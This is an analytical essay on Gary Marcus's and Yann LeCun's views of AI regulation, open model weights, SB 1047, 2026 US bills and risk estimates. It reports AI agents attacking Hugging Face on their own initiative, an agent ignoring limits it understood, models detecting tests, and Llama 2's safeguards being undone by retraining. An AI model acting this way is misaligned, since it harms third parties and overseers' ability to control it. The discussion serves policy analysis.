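In slides for a seminar at the International Monetary Fund, Marcus had imagined two ways the decade might go. In the better one, a global AI agency began work in 2023. In the bleak one, people worried about "AI safety" and those worried about "AI ethics" couldn't agree on anything, Congress "gave up in disgust", and the industry stayed stuck with LLMs. The politics of the bleak scenario mostly came true, since there was no global agency and, for three years, no major American AI law. But LLMs improved far more than he had imagined in it.

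By then he had also lost patience with Altman. At the 2023 hearing he had vouched for Altman's sincerity, which he said was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, recalled an interview from about the same time in which a reporter asked Altman why people should trust him. Altman said, "You shouldn't," and Marcus now agreed.

In late September 2026, President Trump signed an agreement that lists voluntary steps for AI companies and largely lets them police themselves, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Trump also met technology executives on September 29 and said the United States must not lose its lead over China. That evening, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that voluntary measures were not enough. He also called some warnings about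 AI misguided and said the country should set up independent evaluators. Students discuss both points in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026). In a harsher interview six days later, Marcus predicted that AI would lead to deaths and said that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

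In his 2023 testimony, Marcus told Blumenthal that research, which the country needs to keep pace with rivals, is different from deployment on a massive scale. This distinction offers a reply to Trump's point about China, since a government could leave the laboratories alone and still stop a company from offering an untested product to 100 million people. Research and deployment are harder to separate in practice, because sales help pay for the research.

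### The bills before Congress

Congress began to act in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a marked change from June, when one of their sponsors, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, backed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

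Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which two Democrats and one Republican announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

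The table compares Marcus's 2023 requests with these proposals. "Not in the shared design" means the item is not part of the structure common to all three.

| What Marcus asked for in 2023 | Nearest match in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national agency, probably at Cabinet level | All three: a new regulator, but inside the Commerce Department |
| FDA-like review before large releases | MONITOR: approval before release. All three: power to block dangerous models |
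| Audits after release | SAFE: government evaluators inside companies |
| Evaluation by independent scientists | All three: evaluations, which the new regulator would set up |
| Liability, including for indirect harm | SAFE: liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Licensing and watermarking to trace harm | Not in the shared design |
| Disclosure of training data | Not in the shared design |
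| Payment for copyrighted training data | Not in the shared design |
| Research on AI that can reason about values | Not in the shared design |
| A global agency | None of the three could create one without other countries |

Marcus could fairly say that Congress has come around to the institutions he wanted, and MONITOR is close to the license he described to Hirono. But the bills address a different danger, because they cover advanced models and he wanted to cover widely used ones. A cheap, outdated chatbot that gives bad medical advice to 100 million people is what he meant by mediocre-AI risk, and it might never count as advanced. The bills are better suited to the incidents of July 2026, because evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed what its agents were doing before Hugging Face did.

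The liability rules differ in a similar way. SAFE's rules would apply fairly naturally to an agent that attacks a stranger's software project on its own initiative. Marcus was more concerned in 2023 with people who misuse AI deliberately, and the phrase "unintended actions" may not cover a model that does what a fraudster tells it to. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Marcus didn't go that far at the hearing, where he said he wasn't pressing for any sort of pause.

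The White House has also moved toward outside checks since Marcus's autumn interviews. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors hired by a company have some reason to keep it happy. Marcus's copyright proposals also had companies paying for inspections, but the inspectors would have worked for the government.

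## Why LeCun opposes rules on AI research and defends open models

On September 19, 2023, four months after Marcus's Senate appearance, LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee as a witness for Meta. He accepted more regulation there than his reputation suggests. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) wrote of an "urgent need" for democracies to set common AI standards. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He also praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House.

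LeCun's main theme was openness. Meta had begun publishing the weights of its Llama language models, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model and change it. LeCun argued that this let outsiders find faults and gave small businesses tools they could never afford to build. But he added that it "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open", according to the official transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2024). When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what he was proposing, LeCun said Congress should neither require open models nor regulate them "out of existence".

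Some of this was plainly the company's line. Six days earlier, Zuckerberg had told senators that "talented people want to build new things here" (*Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023), and LeCun's written testimony repeats that sentence almost word for word.

He was much blunter a month later. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He said the people asking for such rules wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he also accused the leading companies of a "superiority complex" for thinking that only they could develop AI safely. At the end of October, in a post copied in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*,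 he wrote that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying", and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

### Products, research and what lies between

LeCun's tone changed more than his position, because he separates products from research. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the public should just trust companies to test their own systems. LeCun answered, "that's why we have regulations", and gave the examples of a driving-assistance system and software that reads medical images. He drew the distinction most clearly in January 2026, when he gave evidence to a British parliamentary group. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Do not regulate research and development." But he also said that "there needs to be regulation" wherever someone deploys AI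 that may greatly affect people's rights.

Under LeCun's approach, a laboratory could train any model it liked, but a hospital would need approval to use it to diagnose cancer. Despite their quarrels, Marcus's position is similar, since he also wanted to leave research alone and license wide deployment. They differ over general-purpose chatbots. Marcus would require a safety case for any system with 100 million users, whereas LeCun's examples are specific uses that regulators already oversee.

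Publishing a model's weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay on the Answer.AI site, argues that the law should regulate deployment but not release. Weights are a file of numbers that do nothing until somebody runs them as part of a product or service. LeCun's view is similar. He told the senators to open "the basic technology, not the products that are built on top of it".

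This works well for honest mistakes. A hospital that downloads an open model will apply for approval before using it on patients, but a criminal gang won't. If the model helps with crime, the developer who releases it may be the last person involved who would obey the law.

Research can also harm outsiders before it leads to a product, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LeCun could reply that hacking is already illegal and that Hugging Face can sue. A lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face afterward, but existing law wouldn't have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely.

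### His reasons

LeCun has at least five arguments against rules on research and for open models, and only one of them relies on capability skepticism.

| Argument | Does it depend on doubting AI's abilities? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems are too weak to need such rules | Yes | There being time to write rules later |
| Rules on research entrench a few firms | No | The cost of compliance, and who has to pay it |
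| Control of AI by a few companies is the larger danger | No; it gets stronger as AI does | People relying on AI for most of their information |
| Open models get more scrutiny | No | Defenders using what they find faster than attackers do |
| Open models can reflect more cultures | No | Many groups taking part in the training |

LeCun compared rules on AI research to regulating jet airliners before anyone had invented them. Gizmodo reports that he thought it was too early to regulate for existential risk when no system could match even a cat's ability to learn. He had made a similar point to the senators, telling them that LLMs could not plan or reason.

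The argument was weak even in 2023, because more than 100 million people were already using ChatGPT, and it has become weaker since. Cat-level learning is also an odd threshold, because a model can be superb at breaking into computers while learning far less efficiently than a cat, and the harm it does to its victims depends mainly on its skill at breaking in.

His argument about concentration assumes nearly the opposite about AI. He told Ossoff that within a decade or two, people might do everything online through AI assistants smarter than they are, and that together these assistants would hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He told the British group that people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he considered control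 by a few companies the most dangerous outcome he could imagine.

This worry gained some support in June 2026, when the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press. A company in Paris that had built its business on one of those models could do nothing about the block, but no government can switch off an open model the company has already downloaded.

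LeCun can say without contradiction that AI is weak now and will be powerful later. But anyone who accepts his forecast has to consider what criminals could do with a powerful open model as well as what a monopolist could do with a closed one. Open weights also don't remove every source of concentrated power. Running a large model still requires expensive chips, and a company can own the app that everyone uses even if the model behind it is free.

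The argument about culture has a similar gap. LeCun told the senators that a wide population should contribute to AI, as it does to Wikipedia. But a correction to Wikipedia changes the article for everyone, whereas someone who adapts Llama to Icelandic changes only their own copy. LeCun's answer is federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, describes one such effort, Project Tapestry. In the simplest version, a coordinator averages the results, giving each participant a weight in proportion to its data:

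w = (n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + …) / (n_1 + n_2 + …).

Suppose France contributes 900 documents and Iceland 100, and training moves one parameter to 0.2 in France and to 0.8 in Iceland. The shared model gets (900 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.26, which is close to the French value. Each country keeps its own data, as LeCun wants, but small cultures still have little influence unless the organizers give their data more weight.

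### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

The economic part of LeCun's charge is sound. If a safety review costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on the review, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. A large firm might welcome a rule requiring the review because it would remove smaller rivals. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as Marcus proposed and California later tried to do.

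It is unclear whether this explains what the companies did. If leading firms wanted strict rules to shut out rivals, one would expect them to have supported such rules when legislators came close to passing them. Altman asked the Senate for licensing rules in May 2023, but *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive models. Anthropic first objected but, after amendments, said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", VentureBeat reports. The bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety and two other nonprofits, according to Astral Codex Ten.

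So two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused fought the strictest American AI bill of its time. A subtler version of his charge could still be true, that firms welcome rules they can shape and oppose the rest. Anthropic's weaker draft of a federal law, circulated in 2026, could be an example. But this version is hard to test, because it is consistent with a company either supporting or opposing a bill.

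The men LeCun accused denied it. Hassabis told CNBC in 2023 that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He thought governments should start discussing superintelligence before it became a problem. Altman had already warned the Senate against rules that only companies like his could afford. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

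Meta, LeCun's employer, also had a commercial interest in these positions. It earns its money from advertising, so it could give away a model that OpenAI had to charge for. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. The license for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so Meta's largest rivals could not use it freely. Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, which might have made it liable for what other people did with Llama.

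This doesn't make LeCun insincere. He has kept the same position since leaving Meta, and in January 2026 he openly told the British group that the company had "lost ground" in open models. His new company, though, does research and has no product yet, so a law that exempts research would still suit him. Anyone who accepts that Meta's interest isn't enough to refute LeCun should accept the same about Altman and OpenAI.

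### What open weights add to misuse

Amodei gave the basic case for caution in testimony to another Senate committee in July 2023. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model is willing to do. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reproduces the passage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, thought open source suited basic infrastructure but was less convinced that it suited specific, powerful models.

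LeCun told the senators that developers had been releasing open language models for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". He also said that Meta had given the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had vetted, and had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 misbehave before releasing it. But someone had already leaked LLaMA's weights online, within two weeks, and Llama 2's safeguards turned out to be easy to undo. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

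The extra harm people can do with an open model, compared with a search engine or a closed model, matters more than whether they can misuse it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this extra harm the marginal risk in 2024 and found that most studies had not measured it.

Some of the evidence favors LeCun. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research director, held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72, which suggests that holding back the larger model did little to protect people. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, after first training a copy to be as dangerous as possible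 in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than the company's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models.

Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to carry out much of a hacking campaign. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher rules, and The Decoder reported that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into restricting open models. The incident partly supports both sides. Keeping Claude closed didn't stop the hackers from using it, but it let Anthropic notice them and ban their accounts, which nobody could have done if they had used a downloaded model.

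The strongest recent evidence on open models comes from China. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. So the unfiltered version gained 57.5 points on its predecessor and the filtered one gained 48, which means that about five-sixths of the improvement survived. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

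Filtering training data probably works badly for hacking because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. It may work better when the danger lies in specific facts. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 further training steps on such text, though they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A developer who wants to publish weights can therefore take useful precautions against some dangers, but only before release.

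LeCun's claim about scrutiny is partly right. Outsiders do find faults in open models, and he told the senators that Meta was getting feedback on Llama 2 "all the time". Warner accepted that testing by friendly hackers was an argument for openness. But the comparison with open-source software is imperfect. A programmer can find a mistake in a web server by reading its code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Meta can also publish a corrected version of a model, but it can't withdraw the old one from people who prefer it.

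Bengio (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that he had supported open source all his life but didn't regard it as "an end in itself". His position fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against open weights. The early fears about open language models were exaggerated, and so far researchers have not shown that such models have caused a catastrophe. But an open model that scores 81% on a hacking test is far more capable than GPT-2, and the good record of weaker models is little evidence that it is safe.

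### SB 1047

Marcus and LeCun took opposite sides on the California bill, which makes it the best direct comparison between them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. When the legislature passed it that August, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules.

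These duties began before a developer had anything to sell, so the bill regulated research, which LeCun opposes, and not only products. The bill also worried people who publish models, because if someone spent less than $10 million retraining an open model, the original developer still had these duties for the retrained version. A company like Meta might have stopped publishing its best models, which would have hurt the start-ups that built on them, even though the bill exempted those start-ups. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face liked the aim of making developers more accountable. But he told Fortune (2024) that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of who builds large models, since public and charitable organizations might do so too. The investment firm a16z objected that the bill regulated models instead of malicious uses, and that it was unclear which expenses counted toward the $100 million.

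LeCun attacked the bill's supporters that September, a day after Hinton backed a letter in its favor from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. He said many of the supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

Marcus wanted the governor to sign California's AI safety bill. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he called regulating AI a rational and "entirely ordinary" idea. He expected that once the law was in force, people would see that companies had stayed in California and innovation had continued. The essay's full title adds that the law "won't be nearly enough", which fits his wider views, because the bill ignored the cheap, unreliable systems that worried him most. In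 *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, he pointed out that drug companies and aircraft makers already have to test their products against set standards.

LeCun's criticism hardly applied to Marcus, who also thought that employees of AI companies overestimated how close they were to AGI. Their factual disagreements were about how the bill would affect open models and investment in California, and whether systems far short of AGI could help cause a disaster. They also disagreed about values. Marcus thought a developer should have to show that a powerful system is reasonably safe before releasing it. LeCun put more weight on the freedom to do research and on the danger of leaving AI to the few companies that could comply.

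Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as a "light touch" measure that put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. LeCun had praised such promises to the Senate as a critical step. The bill added legal consequences, including lawsuits, and Meta and other companies fought these hardest.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He said it might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting. The first objection is close to Marcus's reason for wanting more regulation, and LeCun could agree with the second.

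A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require a shutdown switch or outside audits, or make developers liable for catastrophes. Its requirements are fairly close to the transparency LeCun told the Senate he would welcome. The law took effect in January 2026, and the leading laboratories stayed in California and kept speeding up. That supports Marcus's prediction a little, but the heavier law might have had different effects, especially on open models.

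### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people have signed. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing such work, but they do not yet ask for a slowdown.

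Amodei went further in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet". In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. He also proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. LeCun opposes this kind of rule on research.

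Other critics suspected self-interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". But companies can also have commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, told a conference to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

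LeCun answered the calls in Seoul on October 12. Park reports that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have built. He also thought AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and take control.

The exception for mathematics and software considerably weakens the argument, because AI research consists largely of those two subjects and the employees' statement is about automating AI research. Gradual progress is also less reassuring than it sounds. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task AI can complete would grow 32-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect.

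On November 22, LeCun repeated his accusation of regulatory capture when he reposted a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony. He wrote that since GPT-2, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and called this a new form of "medieval obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic.

The charge fits some kinds of slowdown better than others. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading laboratories had to wait, the open models would catch up and Amodei would lose control of the field. If every developer had to wait, governments would need a way to stop people from training and publishing powerful open models, and LeCun would have good reason to object.

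## What separates doubt about capabilities from doubt about risk

LeCun calls language models a dead end, but in Seoul he made an exception for mathematics and programming. This was a real concession, yet it left him no more worried than before. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of his confidence about safety rested on doubts about what AI can do.

A simple formula helps here. The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by some date is roughly

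(chance that someone builds it by then) × (chance that it escapes control once it exists) × (chance that people then fail to recover).

Doubt about capabilities lowers the first factor, and LeCun's argument about guardrails lowers the second. The third depends on whether people could regain control and repair the damage. The product leaves out harm from weak systems, so a complete estimate has to add that harm as a separate term. Marcus's mediocre-AI risk belongs in that term, so he could set the first factor to zero and still want a regulator.

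Here is an example with invented numbers. Ada and Ben both see a 5% chance that anyone will build an advanced AI by a given date. If one is built, Ada thinks there is a 30% chance that it would escape control, while Ben puts that chance at 0.5%. Both think that if it escaped, there would be a 30% chance that people failed to recover. Then a run of breakthroughs convinces them both that the chance of someone building one by that date is 90%.

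| | Chance of escape | Catastrophe, if the chance of building it is 5% | Catastrophe, if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 0.45% | 8.1% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 0.0075% | 0.135% |

Both estimates grow 18-fold. Ada's rises from about one in 220 to one in 12, so she should be alarmed. Ben's reaches only about one in 740, so he can admit he was completely wrong about AI's abilities and stay fairly calm without contradicting himself. Further breakthroughs will hardly change either estimate, since the first factor can only rise from 90% to 100%. Evidence about control could still change Ben's mind, and if he accepted Ada's 30%, his estimate would also be 8.1%.

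Real arguments usually have more steps. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises and estimates a chance of more than 10% by 2070, up from about 5% a year earlier. He warns that adding premises tends to lower the estimate, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. Using very few has the opposite effect, because it hides how many things have to happen. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists another precondition, that some systems know they are AIs and can tell training from real use. Newer models suspected a test in the replay of the Mythos 5 attack, which suggests that this precondition is starting to hold.

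*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the total, which run from 0% for LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. LeCun expects machines to match people one day, so his 0% has to come mainly from the second and third factors.

### What the advances of 2026 should have changed

The proofs and long software tasks of 2026 are mostly evidence about the first factor. Marcus has a decent argument for raising it only a little after the Riemann proof, since few fields have anything like the proof checker Lean. But he needs other explanations for the progress in software and hacking, and each new exception makes his general doubt less convincing. He changed his view somewhat in October, when he conceded that OpenAI's new system might be a real step toward AGI, but the evidence probably justified a larger change.

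Marcus's policy views didn't need to change as models improved, because they rest on the separate question of risk. Better models make fewer mistakes per answer, but they also help criminals with harder jobs, so progress gave him no clear reason to worry less. He has kept the questions of capability and risk separate fairly well. In the September post where he dismissed extinction by 2030, he also wrote that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks.

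LeCun, like Ben, gives a low figure for loss of control, but his applies to machines with built-in guardrails, and he calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". Calculating the risk on his view therefore requires two products, one for each design, and the events of 2026 affect them differently.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone with his views gives LLMs a 1% chance of being the first route to advanced AI by some date, and gives a design with guardrails 49%. The chance of escape is 30% for the LLM and 0.5% for the other machine, and the chance that recovery fails is 30% for both. The risk of catastrophe is

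(0.01 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.005) × 0.3 ≈ 0.16%.

If the year's results persuade this person to raise the LLM route to 25%, the risk becomes

(0.25 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.005) × 0.3 ≈ 2.3%.

That is a 14-fold rise for someone whose view of guardrails hasn't changed. So LeCun's confidence about safety may depend heavily on his doubt about LLMs, even though his best-known argument about safety doesn't mention that doubt.

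LeCun can avoid this conclusion by arguing either that an unsafe LLM would cause only accidents that people could recover from, or that LLMs will stall outside mathematics and programming. He took roughly the second route in Seoul, where Park reports that he said robots will need an entirely new kind of system. He may be right, but then his risk skepticism depends partly on a forecast about LLMs, and some of his earlier forecasts about them failed.

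The incidents of July 2026 are evidence about the other two factors. The Mythos 5 replay should have raised anyone's estimate of how likely an LLM agent is to ignore limits it understands. In LeCun's favor, people stopped the agents in both cases, which is weak evidence that people can recover from failures of that size. Forlini reported that LeCun had "zero concerns", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the replay.

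### Four combinations of belief

Doubting AI's capabilities and doubting its risks are separate positions. A person can hold either, both or neither, and there are well-known people in each of these four groups. News coverage tends to sort people into two camps, as in the title of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The table includes the harm in question because a person can belong in different columns for different harms.

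| | Expects serious harm | Doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Expects machines to match people | Bengio and Hubinger: loss of control, possibly extinction | LeCun: extinction |
| Doubts that this is close | Marcus and Marcetic: damage from unreliable systems already in use | Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor: takeover by a superintelligence |

Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Bengio and Hinton argue intelligent machines could endanger human civilization. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans puts him in the same group. The Tom's Hardware article on his estimate, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, also quotes a departing employee who says AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

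LeCun has high hopes for machines and little fear of them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the reasons he gave in July for leaving Meta. They were reasons to drop one design and pursue another, and they hardly suggest that he doubts machines in general.

People who share Marcus's position often fear AI because they doubt its abilities. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready, and that those who don't know the technology tend to accept its answers even when they are wrong. On this view, the danger comes from the gap between a system's reputation and its real ability, so a weaker system with the same reputation would do more harm.

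Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doubts both AI's capabilities and the risk that it will cause a catastrophe. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it does great harm when it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools. They think people can stay in control of AI, but they take other harms seriously, such as growing inequality.

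Marcus and LeCun would each move to a different cell of the table if its headings changed. If the harm in question were extinction by 2030, Marcus would join Jordan in the right column, among those who doubt the risk. LeCun would move to the bottom row, with those who doubt AI's capabilities, if the question were about LLMs.

Some people attack the second factor without taking a position on the first. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence. Machines would have to pursue power so far that they disempowered humanity; it isn't enough that power is useful for most goals. He finds that neither the leading defenses nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this strong version. If he is right, Ada has no good basis for her 30%, however quickly AI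 improves.

### Whether the two beliefs travel together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, held video calls and made forecasts. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

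The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Few participants persuaded anyone on the other side. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the public and political response to AI.

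| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
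| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first row is the best evidence that the two kinds of doubt can come apart. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives a rough figure for the danger once such AI exists. It is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, a 170-fold difference between people who agreed almost exactly about the technology. (Dividing medians is crude, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.)

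The second and last rows, however, show that the two groups did disagree about capabilities, specifically about how much power those capabilities would bring and how soon. Their forecasts for explosive growth didn't overlap. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption by businesses. They thought AI could beat people at most mental work without being much use for taking over the world.

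The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. News that AI was solving new mathematical problems would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and would have changed the median concerned participant's only slightly. By that standard, the Riemann proof shouldn't have made the skeptics more afraid. The skeptics had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025.

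The skeptics said they would raise their estimates of the risk if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance by 2030, compared with 25% for the concerned group. The attack on Hugging Face included some worrying behavior of this kind, but it didn't show that the agents could survive an effort to shut them down.

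A study of 22 people can't show how common any of these views are, and this one recruited people because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for it and suggested many of the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues also doubt that people can say reliably how a future event would change their minds. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants treated this as a sign of greater danger after about ten minutes' thought, but after about an hour their median answer was that it would make them less worried. A later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

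Field surveyed a larger group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least 50% (77% minus 27%) thought researchers should be concerned but did not agree that existing methods could produce AGI. Some of them may have been undecided about the methods, because the survey allowed a neutral answer.

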